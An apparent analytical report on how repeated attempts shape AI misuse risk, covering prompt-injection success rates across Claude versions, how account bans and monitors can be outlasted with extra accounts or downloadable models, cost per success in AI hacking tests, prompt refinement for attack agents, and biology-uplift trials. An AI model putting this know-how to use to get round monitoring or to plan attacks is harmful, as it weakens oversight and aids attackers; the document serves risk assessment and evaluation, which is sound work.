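| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
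| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures reflect the usual effect of uneven difficulty. If every task had a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The Opus 4.6 results varied greatly with the setting. No attempt succeeded in the coding test, but at least one of 200 attempts usually succeeded when the model was operating a computer.

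Newer models do seem much harder to attack. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, as its most robust model so far on the external indirect-injection benchmark. But the 63% at 100 attempts and the 2.0% at 15 attempts come from different tests, so the gap between them overstates the progress by an unknown amount. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, similarly cautions that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through in a public challenge where some 6,000 attempts failed.

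Readers also have to check what a success rate is a share of. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded with its improved safeguards. If every environment faced 100 attacks, the share of environments with at least one successful attack could be anywhere from 1.4% to 100%. It would be 76% if every attack had the same independent chance of success.

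Other developers have published less than Anthropic. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic reported results for several different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta offered a test set but no results for multiple attempts.

### Limits on the number of tries

ASR@1000 only matters if the attacker gets 1,000 tries. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can monitor each account's requests and close accounts that look suspicious. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, and each failed try leads to a ban with probability d = 5%. The chance of a success before the ban is p / (p + (1 − p)d), or about 9%. With 1,000 uninterrupted tries, it would be over 99%. An attacker with ten accounts has a 62% chance, so bans are much less effective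 if new accounts are easy to open and the developer can't tell that they belong to the same person.

Monitors, like judges, raise false flags. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests would flag 63% of honest users at least once in their first 100 requests. The developer could hardly ban people at the first flag, and every extra flag it tolerates gives an attacker more tries.

Hosted models can have other controls besides account bans. For chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic lists classifiers that check conversations in real time, restrictions on who can get exemptions from them, and rapid responses to newly discovered jailbreaks. A rapid response can lower p for every account partway through an attacker's series of tries. Access can also depend on the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same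 underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. An ASR measured on one therefore may not hold for the other. Account bans do little against prompt injection, because the hidden instructions reach the model through the victim's account.

None of these controls works on a model that anyone can download. The attacker runs it on a private machine, where the developer cannot see the requests, close an account or repair the copy after someone finds a jailbreak. Only the cost of computing limits the number of tries, and the 5,000 answers in the Llama 2 experiment came from a model small enough to run on a good home computer. The attacker can also retrain the copy, and refusal rates measured on the original may then no longer apply. A risk assessor should assume that a determined attacker will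 eventually get a downloadable model to comply, and concentrate on whether its help would work.

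## Recognising a success among many failures

An attacker who gets a model to comply still has to find out whether its help works. Best-of-k scores assume a verifier that never makes mistakes. Most real checks let some wrong answers through, and when right answers are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the answers that pass are wrong.

Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a check passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts there are 100 right answers, which all pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 99 pass. About half of the 199 passing answers are therefore wrong. More generally, if attempts succeed with probability p, and the check passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are right is

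ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts, k, does not appear in this formula. Someone who takes the first passing answer will need about 50 attempts, and that answer will be right about half the time. A million attempts would produce far more passing answers, but still only about half would be right. With the same check, 92% of passing answers are right when p is 10%, but only 9% when p is 0.1%. For passing answers to be 99% reliable when p is 1%, the check could pass no more than about one in 10,000 wrong answers.

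Missing some right answers is less serious than accepting wrong ones. A check that rejects every wrong answer and half of the right ones doubles the number of attempts needed, but every answer it accepts is right.

A check can save a lot of work even if half the answers it accepts are wrong. In the example, it cuts the number of answers the user has to try from about 100 per success to about two. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of right answers to 99%, provided its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Whether 50% is good enough depends on the consequences of acting on a wrong answer. An attacker who can discard a wrong answer and try another may accept that rate, but a company that would ship the faulty result to customers would not.

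### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in code. They used two sets of short programming problems, including the 164 on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex. Each problem came with a few tests, and a later version of each set added much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues let models retry until an answer passed the original tests, then checked whether it was correct using the thorough tests. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned fractions into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

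The weaker a model was, the more often its passing answers were wrong. This limits how far a weak model can catch up by retrying. If a strong model is right on 90% of single attempts, and only 80% of a weak model's passing answers are right, the weak model can't match it however many times it tries. Several models in the study could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. With a perfect check, though, a weak model can keep trying until it succeeds on any task where its chance of success is above zero. An attacker with a weaker downloadable model therefore depends heavily on the quality of the check.

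More attempts can also make the accepted answers less reliable. For any one task, the share of passing answers that are right stays the same. Across a set of tasks it falls, because the easy tasks pass early and the hard ones are left. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of success per attempt on half of its tasks and a 0.1% chance on the rest. A check passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the user accepts the first answer that passes. With one attempt per task, about 97% of accepted answers are right. If the system keeps trying until every task has a passing answer, about 54% are.

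| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a right answer accepted | Tasks with a wrong answer accepted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| 6 | 49% | 3% | 46 points |
| 100 | 53% | 31% | 22 points |
| No limit | 54% | 46% | 8 points |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, this user should stop after six attempts even if further attempts are free. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When they counted the harm of a wrong answer as four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the harm was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all. For some models, though, wrong answers built up slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

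These results came from 2024 models on small coding exercises, so the figure of five attempts has little bearing on current systems. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any imperfect check.

### Attacks that confirm themselves

Computer intrusion suits retries unusually well because the attacker can usually tell from the target's response whether an attempt worked. Wei and colleagues note that in code-breaking, a readable message or a valid signature shows at once that the method worked. In an attack on a database, the attacker can see success by gaining new privileges or retrieving data that should have been out of reach.

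Wei and colleagues add a second condition, that success has to be worth the cost of the attempts. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, brings in over $1 billion a year, and software companies pay rewards to people who report bugs. Both attackers and defenders can therefore justify spending a lot on computing when they know they will recognise a success.

An attacker's check on whether an attempt worked is perfect in the hacking exercises that researchers use as tests, where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. It is slightly less reliable elsewhere, because a program that crashes may not offer a way in, a stolen password may be out of date, and a system that lets an intruder in may be a decoy. An attacker can usually settle such doubts with a further check. The bigger difficulty is that the attacker may have to carry out an attempt on a live system to check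 it, and the defender may be watching.

In fraud and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), the sender doesn't need to judge which of 10,000 messages is convincing, because the people who are convinced reply, type in a password or pay. If one recipient in 1,000 responds, the sender can expect about ten responses and has almost no chance of getting none. A reply can be a false positive, since someone may answer and then back out, wasting the fraudster's time, but a payment confirms that the fraud worked. As with intrusions, retries help much less against one particular target, because an unconvincing first message may put that person on guard.

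### When a trial is slow and its result unclear

Retries are much harder to exploit in biological and chemical misuse, because a person following an AI system's advice has to do physical work that takes time and uses up materials. If one attempt takes a week, the person can make about 50 in a year. With a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in that year is about 39%, assuming the attempts are independent and the person would recognise a success. An automated attack on a copied program that makes an attempt every ten minutes would make 50 in about eight hours.

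A beginner also learns little from a failed experiment, because the result can look the same whether the advice was wrong or the beginner followed it badly. Professionals face this problem too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks from wet labs, where people handle biological samples, and describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of everyday work there. Someone with a harmful purpose has a further problem, because fully testing the finished product could injure them or reveal the plan.

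A model can write dozens of plans in an hour, but a person who needs a model to write the plan often can't tell a good one from a bad one. Tests that score plans on paper have the same weakness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by Reflection, Beam's developer, to see whether Beam helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the rival model Kimi K3 did. Graders looked for 14 features that a workable plan should contain, and nobody tested a plan in a laboratory. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The results don't support a conclusion that strong, because a trial with a small sample and a large outlier may fail to detect such help.

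### Novices in the laboratory

A better test is to put novices in a laboratory, some with AI and some without, and compare what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the non-profit organisation Active Site ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one that could use the internet and one that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

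Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions, so the result resembles a best-of-k rate, where k is the number of attempts that fit into eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and a large improvement. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

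Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

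Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next. The records of one task fit this explanation. The models often gave wrong advice about which materials to use. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate. In the task of growing cells, heavy users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed than light users.

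An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees with no laboratory experience two attempts at a routine procedure with bacteria. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two. Either total would tell us little with such small groups. Experts also gave hints to participants who got stuck, which partly replaced the judgement that a novice lacks.

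The gains look much larger when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. They randomly assigned 47 participants to work either with AI or without it, and another ten alternated between the two. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. But novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them.

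The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people weren't using the models to their full potential. Some novices may also have received a right answer and failed to recognise it, which would be another case of the verifier problem. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the difference between the two larger studies as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That reading seems fair, although the studies also differed in their tasks and measures of success.

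### Was it the hands or the advice?

The Active Site result surprised many specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Hong and colleagues quote the survey's forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's authors writes in a post for the testing organisation METR (2026) that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

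The same post warns against relying too heavily on the trial. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Outsiders may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Laboratory trials could therefore underestimate what a model can do in practice. Four new frontier models also came out while the trial was running.

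*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, is a more direct challenge. It examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from a lack of practical skill. But many people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 used a workable combination in their final attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, roughly double the 21% implied by the original count.

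That leaves 31 people whose last attempt could not have worked however skilfully they carried it out. They had weeks to try again, but extra attempts do little for someone who repeats the same mistake without noticing it. The reanalysis cannot show how many of them would have succeeded with better advice, since they might have failed later for other reasons. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions, so they expect a new trial could find a larger effect. This seems likely for the parts of the work that depend on choosing correctly. Nobody has yet published a trial of comparable size with 2026 models, so their effect on completing the whole sequence is still unknown.

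The other dispute is about how long it takes to learn the physical work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue that people treat very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision and learn to spot common failures in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual describes takes years. The novices' eight weeks may have been long enough to learn the movements but too short to learn how to interpret the results. Jia and colleagues add that some expert judgement may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome, so they consider inexperience a weak protection. These are experienced scientists' estimates rather than measurements, but they are a good reason to think that someone with a year to spare might do better than the participants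 did.

The trials also provide little evidence about people who already have the relevant training. Experts can reject bad advice before spending a week on it, so they can make better use of a model that is often wrong. METR's post calls for trials with teams of experts but acknowledges that these would be much harder to run. All of this evidence concerns biology. Chemical misuse involves some of the same obstacles, including slow physical work and danger to the person doing it, but the results don't necessarily apply to it.

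### Useful work that can exploit retries

Mathematicians, like attackers, can benefit from a system that usually fails. They can write a proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof checker test every step. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as verifiers that never pass a wrong answer. A system that finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts is useful to anyone who can run that many, because the checker rejects the failures without anyone having to read them. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, but one careful reading covers all 10,000 attempts as long as the statement stays the same.

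Protein design has a slower and less reliable check. Researchers use AI to propose new proteins that should attach to a chosen target, then make them and measure which ones attach. If one design in 20 works, a laboratory that tests 96 designs, the number that fits on a standard plate, has a 99% chance of at least one success. The measurement can be wrong, so researchers repeat it on the few designs that pass. This check covers only the first stage of a long process, and a protein that attaches to its target may still fail as a medicine.

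These researchers work in the same broad field as the novices in the trials, but they can make much better use of retries. They can test many candidates in parallel, know what a good result looks like and can compare each result with samples with known properties. A skilled group with harmful aims and a good laboratory would share some of these advantages, which is another reason not to treat a novice's success rate as a measure of all biological misuse.

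Much ordinary work lacks a check of this kind. People often ask for advice because they can't judge the answer themselves, so ten different answers to a medical or legal question may leave them no better off than one. Taking the most common answer helps when the system is usually right. But if it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, asking more often makes that answer more likely to win the vote. Stroebl and colleagues note that the gains from voting quickly level off and that it can lower accuracy on hard tasks. Voting is also hard to apply when answers are long and no two are alike.

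Software falls between the two. A programmer with thorough tests can let a system retry until it passes them, but tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to check, and many projects have few. A model can write more tests, though these may reject good programs as well as accept bad ones. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the faulty programs that passed the tests were harder to read than the correct ones, for instance because they ignored naming instructions. In open-ended projects, where part of the job is deciding what the program should do, a person usually has to read each version, which can take up the time the retries were meant to save.

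Customer service offers even less room for retries, because each customer gets one conversation and a refund sent to the wrong person costs money even if the next attempt would have been correct. A shop could have the system draft ten replies and a second model choose between them, but the second model would be an imperfect verifier and would have to catch each mistake before the reply or refund went out.

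## What repeated attempts cost

Someone who can recognise a success still has to pay for the failures that come before it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c on average, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so it costs about c/p. Irregular calls this the expected cost per success and estimates it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. Even at a 1% success rate, a success costs only about $100 if each run costs $1.

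Irregular gives two results from its own hacking tests.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Each run of the second challenge cost about ten times as much as a run of the first, so a success cost over four times as much, even though the model was more than twice as likely to succeed. Irregular thinks testers should treat both challenges as practically solved, which is reasonable only if the attacker can retry freely.

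The $224 is an average, and individual attackers could pay much more or less. At 1.7% per attempt, half of them would succeed within 41 attempts, spending at most about $156. One in twenty would still not have succeeded after 175 attempts, having spent about $670. As a rule, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs to budget about three times the expected cost.

### Paying for the failures

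Successful runs cost less than average because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while many failed runs continue until they hit the tester's limit. In the second challenge the limit was 1,000 steps, and the figures imply that an average failure cost about $41.60. A success took about 24 runs costing $965 in total, and all but $7 of that went on failures.

Quoting only the price of the successful run is misleading. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would work. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. The cost per success is close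 to $20,000 if only the most serious flaw counts, and well under $1,000 if every finding does.

When every attempt at a task fails, the cost per success can't be calculated, but the money spent still gives a lower limit for it. After n failures, the rule of three puts the success rate p below about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least about nc/3, a third of the total spent. If a tester spends $10,000 on many failed attempts, a success probably costs at least $3,300. If the tester gives up after $2, the result is almost no evidence of what an attacker could afford. Irregular uses the same two amounts to argue that testers should always report what they spent on an unsolved task, including on tools or human help for the model.

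Irregular also treats zero successes as a sign of a likely capability limit. That result supports a weaker conclusion, that a success costs more than a certain amount in that setup.

Whether an attacker would pay for repeated attempts depends on what a success is worth. Xiao, Killian and colleagues could compare cost and value directly because they studied smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In October 2025 they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated blockchain so that nobody lost money. The runs cost $1.22 each and $3,476 in total. The agent found two contracts it could rob, a success rate of 0.07%. Each success cost an average of $1,738 and brought in an average of $1,847, for an average profit of $109.

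An attack like this is profitable when p, the success rate per attempt, is greater than the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success. Here the break-even rate was 0.066%, and the agent barely exceeded it. With only two successes, the true cost per success could plausibly be from about $480 to $14,000, so the profit may have been luck. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found no exploit, and many of those may not have been exploitable. An attacker who chose targets better would spend less per success.

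### Longer attempts or more of them

An attacker can spend money on more attempts, each from a fresh start, or on longer attempts with a larger token budget (the limit on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt). The attacker can also use each failure to change the next attempt. A pass@k score from identical fresh starts measures only the effect of buying more attempts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with Irregular to test longer attempts at hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, a run cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. A tester who stopped at 10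 million tokens to save a few dollars per run would have recorded those tasks as ones the models couldn't solve.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An invented example shows how this affects the cost per success. Suppose a task is impossible with 1 million tokens, each doubling adds 5 points, every attempt uses its whole budget, and a million tokens cost 20 cents.

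| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% | $0.20 | no successes |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8.00 |
| 4 million | 10% | $0.80 | $8.00 |
| 8 million | 15% | $1.60 | $10.67 |
| 32 million | 25% | $6.40 | $25.60 |

As attempts get longer, the cost per success falls at first, because very short attempts never finish. It then rises, because each doubling of an attempt's price adds only 5 percentage points to the success rate. A success costs least, about $7.54, when attempts run to about 2.7 million tokens. An attacker who can retry freely would do best to buy many attempts of about that length, and one who gets a single try, the longest attempt available. A tester who reported only the 32-million-token result would make a success look more than three times as expensive as it needs to be.

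AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in cost per success in their own results on difficult challenges. AISI says the cost rises because extra steps often just prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. It recommends calculating the cost per success at several budgets to find where it is lowest.

Results from a newer model show the rising part of the curve. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash three times on each of 39 hacking challenges from a set called Cybench. With a limit of $2.10 per run, it succeeded in 86.4% of runs, for $48.88 in total. If they had stopped each run at $0.80, it would have succeeded in 76.1%, for $30.43. Raising the limit therefore increased the cost per success from about 34 to 48 cents, and the dozen extra successes cost about $1.50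 each. (The paper's own figures, $1.03 and $1.45, are three times as high because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the number of successes in an average round.)

Short attempts can't always replace long ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 289 hacking and software tasks, a task that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. A time horizon therefore means little unless the tester also states the budget.

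### Seven tests with larger budgets

Long attempts may be unusually helpful in hacking. To find out, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI unusually large token budgets on five other tests, and added earlier AISI results from two sets of hacking tasks. They also reanalysed the runs to see how ten short attempts would compare with one long attempt using the same total number of tokens.

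| Test | Usual budget and largest tried (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Success with one long attempt | Success with ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
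| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software tests were small because the tests' usual budgets were already large, not because software work needs few tokens. AISI puts the gain from raising their budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens at about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within a budget of only 16,000 tokens. On the larger set of hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

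Ten short attempts helped most on the expert questions and the medical conversations, where each answer takes few tokens. But these are best-of-ten scores, so a user would need a reliable way to pick the best answer to benefit fully. On the other three tests, splitting the budget into ten attempts helped only near the largest token budgets. With smaller budgets, a single long attempt did better because a tenth of the budget was too little to finish the work.

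Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. That comparison used only 12 problems, and the wider trend rests on six models, so neither is firm evidence. If the trend is real, best-of-k tests with short attempts will increasingly understate what models can do for the same money.

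McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit several answers within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. On the other three tests, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Feedback that an answer is wrong, with no further detail, can sometimes improve the next try, and an attacker often gets that feedback from the target just by trying.

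### Learning from failed attempts

Wei and colleagues studied what an attacker could gain by changing the agent instead of only rerunning it. They assumed the attacker had a small computing budget and no help from experts or stronger models. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a downloadable coding model, inside existing software that let it run commands. They tested it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. They took 90 usable tasks from a high-school competition and used 54 for development and 36 for testing. They also used 200 university competition tasks and the 40 professional-level tasks in Cybench to measure the effects of more and longer attempts.

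They tried five ways to improve the agent:

- **More attempts.** The agent started afresh up to ten times. Success rates rose on all three sets, but each extra attempt added less than the one before.
- **Longer attempts.** The researchers raised the limit on rounds, each consisting of a command and its result, from 10 to 30. This helped too, although the agent sometimes got stuck issuing the same command over and over.
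- **Prompt refinement.** After a failure, the same model read the record of what had happened and rewrote the opening instructions for the next attempt, including something to stop doing and something to try.
- **Self-training.** The researchers collected 33 successful runs on the development tasks and trained the model on them. Five passes through this material improved results on the test tasks. Ten passes raised the single-attempt rate on the development tasks further but lowered the best-of-k rate at larger k, because the model's attempts became less varied.
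- **Workflow refinement.** The model proposed changes to the sequence of steps the agent followed, and the researchers kept the versions that did best on the development tasks. The best version beat the original, but the results fluctuated widely from one proposal to the next.

The researchers then compared the methods on the 36 test tasks with a budget of eight hours on one H100 (a data-centre chip), which cost less than $36. The original agent succeeded in 58% of single attempts. The best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least about 81%. This gain compares one attempt with the best of several, so it shows how much improvement $36 of computing can buy, not how much better each attempt became.

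Prompt refinement did best, even with fewer attempts. The computing budget allowed 33 ordinary attempts of 20 rounds but only 15 with refinement, because writing new instructions also took computing time. It would have allowed only five attempts of 50 rounds, so attempts 2.5 times as long would use over six times as much computing. That is roughly what one would expect if the model has to reread the whole record at every round. Self-training or workflow refinement left enough for at most three attempts.

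Because a refined attempt depends on the failures before it, neither 1 − (1 − p)^k nor the counting formula for pass@k applies. A system that fails ten times for lack of one idea may succeed on the eleventh attempt if the record of those failures suggests that idea. An attacker who refines prompts may therefore succeed more often in k attempts than the best-of-k rate from plain resampling indicates. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least increase the number and length of attempts until the results stop improving, and that testers show they have done so. Prompt refinement needs a target that the attacker can reset or copy, so an attacker with only one try has to spend the money on preparation instead.

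The model in this experiment is now old and weak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos has since become the first model to complete every Cybench task. Kassianik and colleagues measured 94.1% on Cybench for GPT-5.5, so the strongest models have almost no room left to improve there. Retrying may also help less than it did, since Xiao and colleagues found that additional runs brought frontier models smaller gains than a year earlier, which matches the trend McFadyen and colleagues saw. The 40% figure therefore can't be applied to current models. But models still have plenty of room to improve on harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, and an attacker could try prompt refinement on the other 140.

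### Prices, skill and easy targets

A cost per success goes out of date quickly. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful smart-contract exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. Switching to a cheaper competing model can lower the cost even more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, compares Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable model released five months later. The two performed about as well as each other on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28 at advertised prices. These prices leave out the harder tasks, and DeepSeek did worse than Opus on a long simulated attack.

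The cost per success doesn't fall with every new model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a lower cost per success than for GPT-5.4, but its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a cost similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Irregular says GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token, but this comparison leaves out failed runs, so it doesn't show that the cost per success fell. Irregular suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar costs so that readers can recalculate when prices change.

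A skilled group that has already built good tools could pay less per success than the tester did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the tester's software could pay more or never succeed. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that small companies have been fairly safe from expert attacks because experts are scarce and have better targets, and that cheap attempts weaken this protection. For a beginner, though, a price of $224 applies only if somebody has packaged the necessary software in a form the beginner can use.

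An average cost per success over a whole set of tasks can also mislead, because it can be low for a system that does very little. In the comparison by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42 by their method of counting, but it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It had refused 106 of its 117 runs, at almost no cost. In a later set of runs, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, it solved 87.2%. Testers therefore need to report cost per success task by task or alongside the success rate.

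Test environments are usually easier than real ones, so the measured cost is too low. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-objective exercises at least once, but only 19 of 197 challenges on real systems that kept their normal defences. Even those tests were controlled, and every run began from the same configuration. An attacker who loses access after a failed attempt may have to find another way in before trying again, and the price of computing doesn't include the work of regaining access.

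## Multi-step attacks built from partial successes

A real intrusion takes many steps, and most of them depend on earlier ones. If an attack has ten steps and each works half the time, a single run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing all ten. An attacker who has to start again after every failure will need about a thousand runs, but one who can keep completed steps and retry only the failed one will need about 20 tries at individual steps. The success rate for whole runs can therefore make an unreliable system look much safer than it is.

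### Starting again or carrying on

Suppose an attack has n steps, and each try at a step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A run that ends at the first failure completes the attack with probability p^n, so the attacker needs 1/p^n runs on average. Most of these runs are short. Every run includes a try at the first step, but it reaches the second step only with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The average run therefore contains 1 + p + p² + … + p^(n−1) tries, which adds up to (1 − p^n)/(1 − p). Multiplying this by the number of runs gives

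average tries when restarting = (1/p^n − 1)/(1 − p).

For ten steps at 50%, that means 1,024 runs of just under two tries each, or 2,046 tries.

If an attacker can retry a failed step without redoing the completed ones, a step with success probability p takes 1/p tries on average, and an attack with n such steps takes n/p. Ten steps at 50% therefore take an average of 20 tries. When some steps are harder than others, the average total is the sum of 1/p over all the steps.

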